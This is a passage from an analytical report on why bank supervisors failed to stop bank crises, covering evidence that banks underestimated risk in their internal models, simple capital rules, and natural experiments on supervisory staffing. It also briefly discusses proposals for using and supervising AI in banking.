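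The bonds were mostly US government debt or mortgage securities with government backing, so the bank was almost certain to get its money back if it could hold them until they matured. But its depositors might withdraw their money before then. Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), reports that 94% of the deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, compared with about 45% across the industry. People with uninsured deposits have good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. Many of the depositors were technology start-ups, which were spending their savings in 2022 because investors had become less willing to fund them.

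The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, was raising interest rates quickly that year. At the end of 2022, the bank reported $15 billion of equity, the value left for shareholders after its debts. At market prices, its equity would have been about minus $3 billion. The rules for a bank of its size counted the losses on its bonds against its required capital only if it sold the bonds, so it appeared to be well above the minimum.

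On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and was trying to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and that evening the bank told regulators to expect withdrawals of another $100 billion. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

Supervisors had most of the facts they needed. The bank had quadrupled in size in a few years and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. Even outside analysts knew about the losses on its bonds. According to Tarullo's summary of the Federal Reserve inspector general's findings, supervisors were reassured that the bank was buying such safe bonds and did not realise how much the bonds' value would fall when interest rates rose. The inspector general also found that the original supervisory team lacked the expertise to oversee a bank growing so fast.

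The supervisors did notice other weaknesses. In its own review, published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve said that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Officials began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and had not completed it seven months later. Supervisors were also slow to respond when the bank reacted to unfavourable model results by changing the models' assumptions instead of its investments. JPMorgan had similarly changed models to get back under its limit.

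By acting faster in late 2022, supervisors could have made the bank raise capital before its depositors panicked. This would not have undone the losses, because interest rates had already risen. To prevent the losses, supervisors would have had to challenge the bank's investments in 2021, when interest rates were low and the bonds looked safe.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Information | Understanding | Authority | Willingness to act |
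|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBS | Mostly available, except on ABN AMRO | Saw the property risk, underestimated the danger from funding and low capital | Broad, but no formal say over the purchase | Low, as a matter of policy |
| HBOS | Supervisors relied too much on managers' assurances | Missed the full extent of the risks | Limited by weak international standards | Low, as a matter of policy |
| Iceland | Incomplete, because owners' links were hard to trace | Too few experienced staff | Strong enough to impose penalties | Low |
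| London Whale | Incomplete, but included two clear warnings | Did not see what the new model implied | Sufficient | Low until the losses became public |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Largely available | Missed the main risk and saw others | Sufficient | Slow |

The entries are judgements, and the columns overlap because an official who does not understand how serious a risk is will also seem unwilling to act on it. Even so, lack of authority explains less than the other three, and reluctance or delay appears in every case. The gaps in understanding were also more basic than the trouble following a bank's mathematics that people usually imagine. Supervisors needed to ask why a number had changed, who owned a borrower and what would happen if depositors left.

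### Why supervisors hold back

Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation after the 2007–09 crisis, thinks such failures will keep happening. Many of the Federal Reserve's criticisms of itself in 2023 repeated those in its internal reviews of supervision before the earlier crisis. Tarullo thinks many supervisors of large banks lack the expertise to find hidden risks, but most of his argument concerns the pressures on them, which would affect experts too.

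Some of the pressure on supervisors is political. In normal times few people want banks to lend less. When US regulators proposed guidance in January 2006 to restrain risky lending on commercial property, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. The problem is not only American, since the FSA dropped its idea of capping RBS's lending at about the time of the US proposal.

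Supervisors also receive lopsided feedback. A bank that thinks its supervisor is too strict can complain to the head of the agency or to a member of Congress. If the supervisor is too lenient, hardly anyone outside the bank will know until something goes wrong, which may take years.

Tarullo argues that agency leaders who want rigorous supervision can make examiners less likely to notice a new kind of risk. Because leaders cannot watch what each examiner does, they issue lists of the risks they want examined. An examiner who works through the list has done what the agency asked and has some protection if the bank later fails. Pursuing a danger that is not on the list takes time away from the official priorities, and superiors may reject the examiner's concern, which can weaken the examiner's standing with colleagues and, if the bank hears of it, with the bank.

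The evidence for this comes partly from Tarullo's conversations with supervisors over the years, which he calls "decidedly unscientific". They told him that a bank's failure is an unlikely event in the future, whereas the consequences of departing from the leadership's priorities are immediate. This account fits Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors focused more on how the bank managed the risk of running short of cash than on how close it was to running short. But the published records contain too little about the supervisors' discussions to confirm that fear for their careers was the reason.

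Tarullo is less persuaded that supervisors are lenient because they hope to work for a bank, since banks want to hire rigorous people. He also doubts the simplest remedies. Tying supervisors' pay to a bank's performance would be difficult, because many people share the responsibility and problems often appear after a supervisor has moved on. Regulators who relied on rules alone would have to set capital requirements so high that banks would lend much less, or that lending would move to companies outside the rules.

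Since the 2007–09 crisis, the Federal Reserve has had a more elaborate way of supervising the eight US banks it considers most important to the global financial system. Supervisors from different teams meet economists and market specialists and can raise worries informally. Tarullo thinks this approach is more likely to catch new risks, but extending it to thousands of other banks would take many more skilled people than the agencies have.

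He considers artificial intelligence the most promising alternative. An AI system with access to confidential supervisory files would look for unusual patterns and flag possible problems. Examiners would have to investigate each one and record their conclusions, and their superiors would have to record whether they agreed. An AI system has no career to protect, so it would flag problems even when the leadership might not want them raised.

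The proposal would probably help supervisors understand a bank's problems more than it would make them willing to act. Supervisors of RBS and Silicon Valley Bank had already identified serious weaknesses but did not insist on changes. In such cases, the written record might matter more than the AI system, because an official who chose to do nothing would have to sign that decision.

### Process or substance

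Banks complain instead that supervisors spend too much time on paperwork, committees and procedures and too little on whether a bank is in financial danger. According to American Affairs, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest US banks, says supervision has become "operational control" of banks. Tarullo accepts part of the criticism. He says examiners who want to show they have covered a priority may issue formal notices about minor faults, or insist that a bank follow some notion of best practice when its own method works just as well.

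The leaders of the US banking agencies have largely adopted the banks' view. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed that supervisors focus on practices likely to cause material financial harm. The next month the Federal Reserve changed its rating system so that a large bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient.

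Silicon Valley Bank supports the banks' argument that supervisors should focus on financial condition, since its supervisors examined procedures while its finances deteriorated, but JPMorgan's London Whale losses are evidence against it. JPMorgan had plenty of capital and made a large profit in 2012 despite the losses. The early warnings all concerned process: breached limits, missing reports and a model that employees ran by hand on spreadsheets. A supervisor who looked only at the bank's financial results would have had little reason to worry until after the losses had occurred.

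Tarullo's main objection to the new policy is that a bank's procedures produce many of the figures supervisors use to judge its finances. If nobody checks how a bank values its loans or tests its models, its reported capital may be wrong. By the same reasoning, supervisors can safely ignore procedures that affect neither these figures nor the risks the bank takes, and the banks' complaint about those procedures is fair.

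### What inquiries can miss

The agencies under investigation, or their successors, conducted most of these inquiries. The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee said that British regulators had been very reluctant to examine their own work on RBS and HBOS. The committee therefore appointed two outsiders, Bill Knight and Sir David Walker, to check that the FSA's account of RBS was fair and balanced (UK Parliament, *Memorandum on FSA's report into failure of RBS published*, 2011). According to Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures*, the committee also appointed advisers to check the HBOS report, and they secured a separate review of the FSA's enforcement decisions by the barrister Andrew Green. Green found inadequacies in how the FSA had made those decisions.

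Agencies that investigated themselves still reached harsh conclusions, but Turner had become the FSA's chairman only in September 2008, so other people had made most of the decisions he criticised. An agency also has a reason to blame a shortage of staff rather than its officials' judgement, because a shortage supports the case for a larger budget. The findings about understaffing in Britain are still credible, because they rest on counts of people and the team grew to 23 only after the crisis. It is less certain that more staff would have changed the outcome. Iceland's commission and the US Senate subcommittee were independent of the supervisors they criticised, and both put much of the blame on officials who did not use the powers or information they had.

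Hindsight affects independent investigators too. Once a bank has failed, they can pick out the warning that mattered from hundreds of letters, meetings and findings, whereas supervisors had to choose among them without knowing which danger would prove real. In 2005, RBS's property lending was one item on a list of 42. It is fairer to judge supervisors on signs that needed explaining whatever happened next, such as JPMorgan's halved risk figure or Silicon Valley Bank's revised assumptions.

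The published accounts also contain little about disagreements inside the agencies. Tarullo points out that, for the American bank failures of 2023, readers often cannot tell from them whether an examiner raised the right concern and a superior overruled it. This matters because better training would help only if nobody had seen the danger.

Finally, inquiries into bank failures leave out the banks that changed course because a supervisor insisted and those that survived with equally small supervisory teams. Research cited in American Affairs suggests that supervisors are usually good at identifying problem banks before they fail. In 2005, the team supervising RBS was about the same size as the teams supervising other large British banks, not all of which needed a rescue, so its size alone cannot explain why RBS failed. A fair test of whether more or better supervisors make banks safer has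 to include the banks that survived.

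## Statistical tests of banks' own risk models

Researchers can test a bank's risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened later. If a bank estimates that 1% of a group of borrowers will default within a year and 2% do, its estimate was too low. One such miss proves little, because an unexpected recession could have caused it. But chance is a poor explanation if banks' estimates are lowest where a low estimate reduces their required capital the most. Economists have looked for that pattern in supervisors' confidential records and in banks' accounts, which cover both surviving and failed banks.

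### One borrower under two sets of rules

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use internal models for their lending, and those 45 accounted for about half of the loans. Each bank had up to five years to move its loans to the new system, portfolio by portfolio, as supervisors examined and approved the model for each. In the meantime it reported estimates for all its portfolios, but only the estimates in approved portfolios affected its capital. The other loans kept their fixed risk weights.

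The delay created a natural experiment, an event that changes a condition for some subjects but not others, for reasons largely unrelated to what is being studied. A company might borrow from two banks, one with an approved model for that kind of loan and one still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the probability that the company would default within a year, but only the bank with the approved model could lower its capital requirement by estimating low.

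For the same company in the same year, default estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. Correcting a gap of that size for the median loan would raise the capital requirement from 5.2% of the unsecured amount to about 6%. In every year from 2008 to 2012, the approved portfolios, whose estimates affected capital, had more defaults than the banks had predicted. In the portfolios awaiting approval, predictions matched defaults closely in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards.

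Supervisors approved the most developed models first, so the order of approval was not random. This should have made the approved estimates more accurate. The approved models were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones and ranked them roughly correctly, but they underestimated how risky the borrowers were.

The size of the error followed the banks' incentives. Under the Basel formula, a small cut in the estimated probability of default saves much more capital on a safe loan than on a risky one. Behn and colleagues sorted the 237,985 observations of loans in approved portfolios into four equal groups by the bank's estimate:

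| Bank's estimate of the yearly probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, using the estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates for all four groups would have added €34.7 billion to the banks' required capital, a 76% increase on the unsecured part of these loans. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates than banks with more capital for the same company in the same year.

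None of this proves that anyone cheated. An honest bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will be keen to lend to it and may win the business from banks with more realistic models. The bank then accumulates borrowers whose risk it has underestimated. Some of the German results fit this account. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio switched to the new system, and the underestimation was concentrated in new lending. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it.

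Interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew these loans were riskier than their models estimated. Banks charged an average of 8.8% in the approved portfolios and 7.9% in the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. A bank that thought a borrower was safer would have little reason to charge it more. But the researchers had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The study also covers only one country, over five years that began with a financial crisis. It does firmly establish that loans under the new system had less capital behind them than the regulation intended, regardless of the bankers' intentions.

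German supervisors had approved all of these models. They were checking hundreds at a time and looked at each one separately, which makes a bias hard to see. Suppose a bank lends to 200 borrowers in the safest group and estimates their yearly probability of default at 0.06%, when it is really 0.53%. These are the averages for that group in the German data. There is about a 35% chance that none of the borrowers will default in a given year. If one does, the bank can reply that even if its model was right, there was an 11% chance of at least one default. A more skilled examiner could not learn much more from the same 200 borrowers. The bias becomes obvious only when someone combines the records of many banks, and Germany's central bank, which shares responsibility for supervision, already held those records.

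### Several banks, one loan

American regulators collect data that allow a more direct comparison. When several banks share a large loan, each must judge the same borrower at the same time. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013, with estimates from fifteen very large banks, and measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median for that loan.

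Some banks consistently estimated lower risk than others. The lowest bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and the highest bank's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from low-capital and high-capital banks differed by up to about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

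Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time and found that its risk estimates tended to be lower when its capital was lower. This comparison accounts for the possibility that a bank with little capital may simply be more optimistic about risk, which would explain both its thin capital and its low estimates. The link between capital and estimates was weaker for borrowers with publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know more. At banks with little capital, the reported estimates also explained less of the interest rate the bank charged, as if its lending staff were relying on information left out of the figures for the regulator.

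The comparison shows which banks were more optimistic than others, but not which were right, because it does not use actual defaults. The sample of fifteen banks is also small, and some were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

The two studies also differ in that the link with capital was strongest for risky borrowers in the United States, whereas the underestimation was worst for the safest borrowers in Germany. Both papers attribute their result to the shape of the same Basel formula. Behn and colleagues point out that a small cut in the estimate saves more capital on a safe loan, while Plosser and Santos note that a bank needs a bigger cut on a risky loan to save the same amount. The studies measured the gap in different ways, so both may be right. Still, each result is weaker evidence for this explanation because the formula could have been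 used to explain either pattern.

### Trading losses

A bank can compare its trading losses with its risk model's estimate every day, whereas loans take years to go bad. The estimate it reports for its trading positions is called value at risk, the figure that JPMorgan's new model halved in 2012. At 99% confidence, losses should exceed value at risk on one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 times on average in a 63-day quarter. This rate should be the same for cautious and reckless banks, because a reckless bank should report a higher value at risk. Each day on which losses exceed the reported figure counts as an exception, and the Basel rules require a bank with too many exceptions in a year to hold more capital.

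Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 a quarter, which looks honest. But it combines calm years, when the models were far too cautious, with the financial crisis, when they failed:

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate model | 0.63 |
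| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Exceptions rose when a bank was short of capital. A fall of one standard deviation in its capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average number. Begley and colleagues attribute this to timing. Underreporting risk saves capital now and any penalty comes later, which benefits a bank that would struggle to raise money this quarter.

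Banks that were short of capital may also have had the models that performed worst in the crisis. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues looked at a threshold in the rules. A bank with up to four exceptions in the past year is in the "green zone". A fifth exception brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Models are unlikely to become that much worse between the fourth exception and the fifth.

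The result depends heavily on one crisis, because there were few exceptions in other years. The rule works about as well as a regulator could hope, with a clear prediction, a daily test and an automatic penalty, and supervisors needed no special skill to count the exceptions. Even so, banks appear to have exploited the delay between the report and the penalty. Begley and colleagues found that they did so most when the whole financial system was under stress and accurate figures mattered most.

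### Approval and the strength of supervision

These three studies show how banks behaved but do not compare stronger supervisors with weaker ones. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) tried to do so using the accounts of 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. It compared each bank's average risk weight (risk-weighted assets divided by total assets) before and after its supervisor approved the bank's internal models.

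The average risk weight fell by 2.9 percentage points after approval, from a typical level of 51.5%. For an average bank, this would raise the reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital. Some of the fall was intended, since the Basel Committee wanted banks with good models to need slightly less capital. Banks may also have moved into safer lending or measured risk better than the old categories did.

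Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that these innocent explanations are not enough. The fall was larger at banks with little capital and in countries where one supervisor oversaw many banks with internal models. It was smaller in countries with stricter rules on outside auditors, such as a legal duty to report misconduct to the supervisor. Among banks that later failed or needed rescue, average risk weights rose beforehand at those using the old rules, as one would expect. They did not rise at those using internal models, and they fell at the weakest of those banks.

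This is the closest any of the studies comes to testing whether overstretched supervisors get worse results, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Countries with strict audit rules differ from others in many ways. A supervisor with many such banks may also have many specialists, so the number of banks is a poor measure of an expertise gap. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loan each bank held, the sample shrank to 148 observations and the overall effect was no longer statistically significant in their main test, although it persisted among weakly capitalised banks. A move into safer lending could therefore explain part of the fall.

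### Asking every bank the same question

Supervisors can also test models by giving several banks the same hypothetical portfolio and measuring how far their results differ. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (July 2013), 32 international banks rated the same governments, banks and large companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but not on how risky they were. The committee then calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change from a starting point of 10% if it used the median bank's risk weights instead of its own. The ratio would move by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks and by as much as two points at the extremes.

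The committee also estimated, using data on more than 100 banks, that up to three-quarters of the variation in their risk weights for lending came from differences in what they owned. The imaginary portfolio consisted mostly of borrowers that very rarely default, for which banks have little data, so the test results probably exaggerate the disagreement on ordinary loans.

Results from banks' trading models varied by roughly as much. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) – Second report* (December 2013), 17 banks calculated the risk of the same trading positions. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the resulting capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the average, and results generally varied more for complex products. When the committee standardized a few assumptions, such as how many years of past prices to include,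 the variation in value at risk fell by about a third.

Disagreement between banks' models is not evidence of manipulation, and the Basel Committee thought some of it was healthy, since banks that all used the same model might all sell the same assets at once. But comparing the models' results takes few resources and shows a supervisor which banks to question. It also partly compensates for the expertise gap, because an official who could not build a model can still ask why one bank's result is half of everyone else's.

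### Sending in specialists

The European Central Bank (ECB), which took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014, tried to close the gap by examining the models themselves. Its Targeted Review of Internal Models ran from 2016 to 2021 and involved 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Specialists checked the data behind each model, how the bank had made its estimates and whether the results met the rules.

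The ECB reported more than 5,000 findings, many of them serious. It concluded that banks could keep using internal models but required many banks to correct theirs. The corrections added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of about 12% for the lending investigated. At a capital ratio of 8%, that increase requires €22 billion more capital. The banks' average ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by about 0.7 percentage points.

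These figures are good evidence that a supervisor with enough skilled people can find faults that earlier approvals missed. They are weaker evidence about the banks' motives, because the ECB was also replacing each country's interpretation of the rules with a single one. There is also no comparison group of similar banks that the ECB did not investigate. The review was slow and selective. Many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so 200 investigations could not cover them all, and banks keep changing their models after the inspectors leave.

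### Rules that need less expertise

Regulators can instead write rules that are easier to check. The best-known case for this is *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, written with Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations that describe its flight, by running so that the angle of its gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. Haldane argued that simple rules can also beat complicated ones in finance, because a complicated model fitted to a short history picks up chance patterns that will not recur.

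Haldane's main evidence came from about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006. The ratio of capital to unweighted total assets was a better predictor of which banks survived the crisis than the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. Haldane still thought supervisors needed expertise, but he wanted fewer of them, with much more experience and a shorter rulebook.

International rules now include two simple checks on internal models. The leverage ratio sets a minimum level of capital, usually 3%, as a share of a bank's total assets whatever their risk. The output floor limits how far a bank's models can reduce its requirement. The bank works out its risk-weighted assets using both its models and the standard weights, and the total it uses cannot be less than 72.5% of the standard figure. For a bank with €100 billion of loans, a standard risk weight of 100% and a modelled one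 of 50%, an 8% capital ratio gives these requirements:

| Rule | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Standard risk weights | €8 billion |
| The bank's own model | €4 billion |
| The bank's own model with the output floor | €5.8 billion |
| Leverage ratio of 3% | €3 billion |

In this example the floor adds €1.8 billion, while the leverage ratio has no effect because the bank already needs more than €3 billion. Without the floor, the leverage ratio would start to matter if the modelled risk weight fell below 37.5%. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* describes the leverage ratio as a back-up and "sense check" for a bank's models. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Basel RWA and rules of thumb in risk management* goes further, citing Haldane in arguing that regulators should move away from risk-based measures altogether.

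Blunt rules also distort banks' choices, because the capital they require doesn't match the risk. A bank limited only by the leverage ratio needs the same capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling company, so it has a reason to choose the loan, which pays more. The output floor has a milder version of the same fault. Once the floor applies, the bank in the example could replace its loans with riskier ones, with a modelled weight of 70% instead of 50%, and would still need €5.8 billion in capital.

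In the theoretical model in *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013), raising a floor on capital reduces lending, which encourages more banks to adopt optimistic risk models and can increase risk. This result holds only when supervisors give banks little incentive to use cautious models. It suggests that a floor works better alongside inspections than as a substitute for them.

The evidence on which measure predicts failure is also less one-sided than Haldane's comparison implies. An earlier version of *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2012) found that for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was more reliable when it was high. That is a reason to keep both, since the risk-weighted ratio discourages reckless lending in ordinary years and the leverage ratio still works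 when the models fail.

The European Union is phasing in the output floor, which started at 50% in 2025, is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the bank in the example needs €4.4 billion, only €400 million more than its own model requires.

An exception weakens the floor further. Most European companies have no external credit rating, and loans to them normally have a standard weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use 65% when calculating the floor if it estimates the company's yearly probability of default at no more than 0.5%. Even a full 72.5% floor would then be about 47% of the loan, below the modelled weight of 50% in the example, so it would have no effect. The exception relies on banks' own estimates for the safest borrowers, the group for which German banks' estimates were least accurate. The Basel Committee had warned in its second trading report that floors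 may not reduce variation between banks if they are based on modelled figures.

The United States has been stricter. Under rules that followed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks calculate their requirements using both standard weights and their own models and must meet the higher result, so their requirement is never below 100% of the standard figure. In 2023 regulators proposed ending the use of internal models for lending. Banks fought the proposal, mainly because it would have raised their total requirements, and regulators dropped it and began work on a replacement. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*, which compares the European, British and American rules, describes implementation of the international framework as fragmented.

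### Models that banks rent

The models in these studies belonged to the banks, so a supervisor could ask to see the data and formulas and to speak to the employee who had chosen them. Banks now also rent AI systems from outside companies, which may change them at any time and may not show the bank how they work.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on how banks should manage the risk of relying on faulty models. It reportedly leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little human involvement. If so, it omits the systems that examiners find hardest to check. Two weeks later the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said regulators were considering how to supervise banks' use of Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that speeds up the search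 for security weaknesses (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*). They were also considering guidance on banks' outside suppliers.

AI could make the problem with capital rules worse. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, argues that AI is very good at finding ways to get the same economic result with a lower capital charge, and will find gaps in the rules faster than supervisors can close them. German banks seem to have found such gaps without AI. The centre also warns that banks using the same few AI suppliers may all react to bad news in the same way at the same time. Its proposals include a direct link through which a supervisor's AI system could test a bank's. The centre's warnings are forecasts, but the studies of internal models make the first one plausible, because they show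 that banks already exploit whatever freedom the rules allow.

Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, think that demanding more documents would be a mistake. Neither the bank nor its supervisor can fully inspect a rented model, so banks would respond by choosing systems that are easy to document over systems that work well. Juneja and Sane want supervisors to examine how the systems behave instead. A bank would record which version of the system made each decision and when an employee overruled it. It would try each update on a small share of cases first and keep the old version ready. Supervisors would collect test cases from past incidents and run them on every bank's system, much as the Basel Committee gave every bank the same portfolio.

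A bank can test a system that decides which late-paying customers get a phone call from an employee and which get an automated message. If it leaves a few accounts on the old method, it can see within weeks whether the new one does better, and for whom. This works because the bank makes thousands of such decisions and soon learns the result of each. Estimates of default on safe loans are harder to test because defaults are rare and the outcome takes at least a year to appear. By the time defaults show that a model was wrong, the bank may have lent billions based on it.

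Juneja and Sane allow for this by reserving stricter advance controls, such as limits on what a system may do by itself, for harm that is irreversible or affects many banks at once. A supervisor would still need enough expertise to decide which uses could cause such harm. It would also have to watch for banks that behave well on the test cases but differently elsewhere, as trading banks did when they limited their exceptions as they neared the threshold and let them rise after crossing it.

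## Pay, staffing and natural experiments in bank supervision

The studies of internal models do not show whether more or better supervisors make banks safer. Comparing closely supervised banks with others cannot show this either, because agencies send more examiners to the banks that worry them, and those banks would look worse even if supervision helped a great deal. Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments in supervision.

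### The office that moved to Dallas

The best evidence comes from savings and loan associations, American lenders that took deposits and mostly made home loans. In the early 1980s, each region had its own supervisors. In September 1983, the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas at a few months' notice, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Only two of the eleven who stayed were field supervisors. They divided almost 500 institutions between them, in a district covering 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, the normal maximum was three institutions per supervisor.

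*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) used the move as a natural experiment. The institutions' rules and the supervisors' legal powers stayed the same. Separate examiners from a federal board in Washington still checked the accounts, but they looked mainly for technical breaches and could not question the value of a loan. The supervisors who resigned had been the ones who judged loans and managers and pressed directors to correct problems. The number of examinations also fell by 28%, and many of those that remained took part of a day instead of several days. Oversight did not return to normal for about two years.

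Congress had recently allowed savings institutions to make riskier property loans, such as those to developers and for commercial buildings. Before the move, the share of assets in such investments followed the same trend in the district as elsewhere. Afterwards, the district's share rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more, on average, than at institutions in other districts under identical federal rules. By the end of 1985 the difference was more than 7 points. The district's institutions also grew 15% to 21% more than the others. Their reported capital ratios improved, but only because they relied more on items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without those items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point, when the average institution's capital was only about 3.5% of its assets.

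Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they left out Texas, where the oil and property boom is an obvious rival explanation, and when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states with little oil. They also picked commercial banks in each district that resembled the savings institutions in size, capital and lending. These banks faced the same local economy but had different supervisors, and their risky lending did not increase.

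In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of inspections. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and the extra risk-taking stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived. But oil prices collapsed that winter, which alone could have discouraged new property lending, so the halt is weaker evidence for the value of supervision than the earlier rise in risk-taking.

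Kandrac and Schlusche also made a rough estimate of the cost. They calculated that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%, which takes the probability from 26%, the failure rate outside the district, to about 31%. That implies roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the government's deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion, or almost $150 million for each person who had resigned. Failures in the district also cost more as a share of the failed institution's assets, by about 30 percentage points after allowing for differences between institutions and local economies. One reason was delay, since institutions that failed in the district were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier.

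This is strong evidence that removing nearly all supervisors is dangerous, especially when lenders have just gained new freedoms and have little capital to lose. It is much weaker evidence about whether a bank with 20 supervisors is safer than one with 15.

### A little more attention

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) used Federal Reserve district boundaries to study smaller differences in supervision. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, and its regional Reserve Banks do the day-to-day supervision. Confidential time records show that examiners spend extra hours on the largest banks in their district, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank may therefore get more attention in a district of small banks than in a district of large ones. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks near the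 top of their district's size ranking with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

The top-ranked banks' share of bad loans was 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings fluctuated less. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, about the same gain in safety as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The difference was larger in downturns. The banks did not earn lower profits or grow significantly more slowly, which counts against the complaint that closer supervision holds back lending.

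The comparison depends on how well the matching worked. The biggest bank in a district may face weaker competition than its match elsewhere, and a bank with comfortable profits has less reason to take risks. Hirtle and colleagues tried to account for this possibility but acknowledge that they could not rule it out. They also cite other evidence that supervision reduces risk. Banks took more risk after a nearby supervisory office closed, and had lower loan losses when the law required more frequent examinations.

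### The same bank under two examiners

Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the 1990s the two have taken turns examining most of these banks, on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. The schedule does not depend on the bank's health, so on average a bank should be in the same condition whichever supervisor examines it. After an examination, the supervisor gives the bank an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements.

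Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly offset these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap was largest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners, but their lending did not slow.

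The federal examiners could have been too harsh, but banks they had rated worse than state examiners did were more likely to get into serious trouble later, and states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. These links are correlations, whereas the difference in ratings itself is hard to explain away because the examinations followed a fixed schedule.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why some states were more lenient than others. For each factor, they estimated how much a difference of one standard deviation changed the gap between federal and state ratings:

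| Difference between states | Effect on state leniency |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | About 50% more |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% more |
| Fewer examiners who later found jobs in finance | About 25% more |
| Less of the budget spent on training | About 10% more |
| Fewer examiners per bank | No systematic effect |
| Smaller budget relative to the assets supervised | No systematic effect |

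States where more examiners had over five years' experience were also stricter, but unemployment had the largest effect. State officials seem to have gone easier on banks when a crackdown might eliminate local jobs, which is a failure of willingness rather than understanding. Measures of political corruption explained almost none of the variation in strictness.

### Hours or skill

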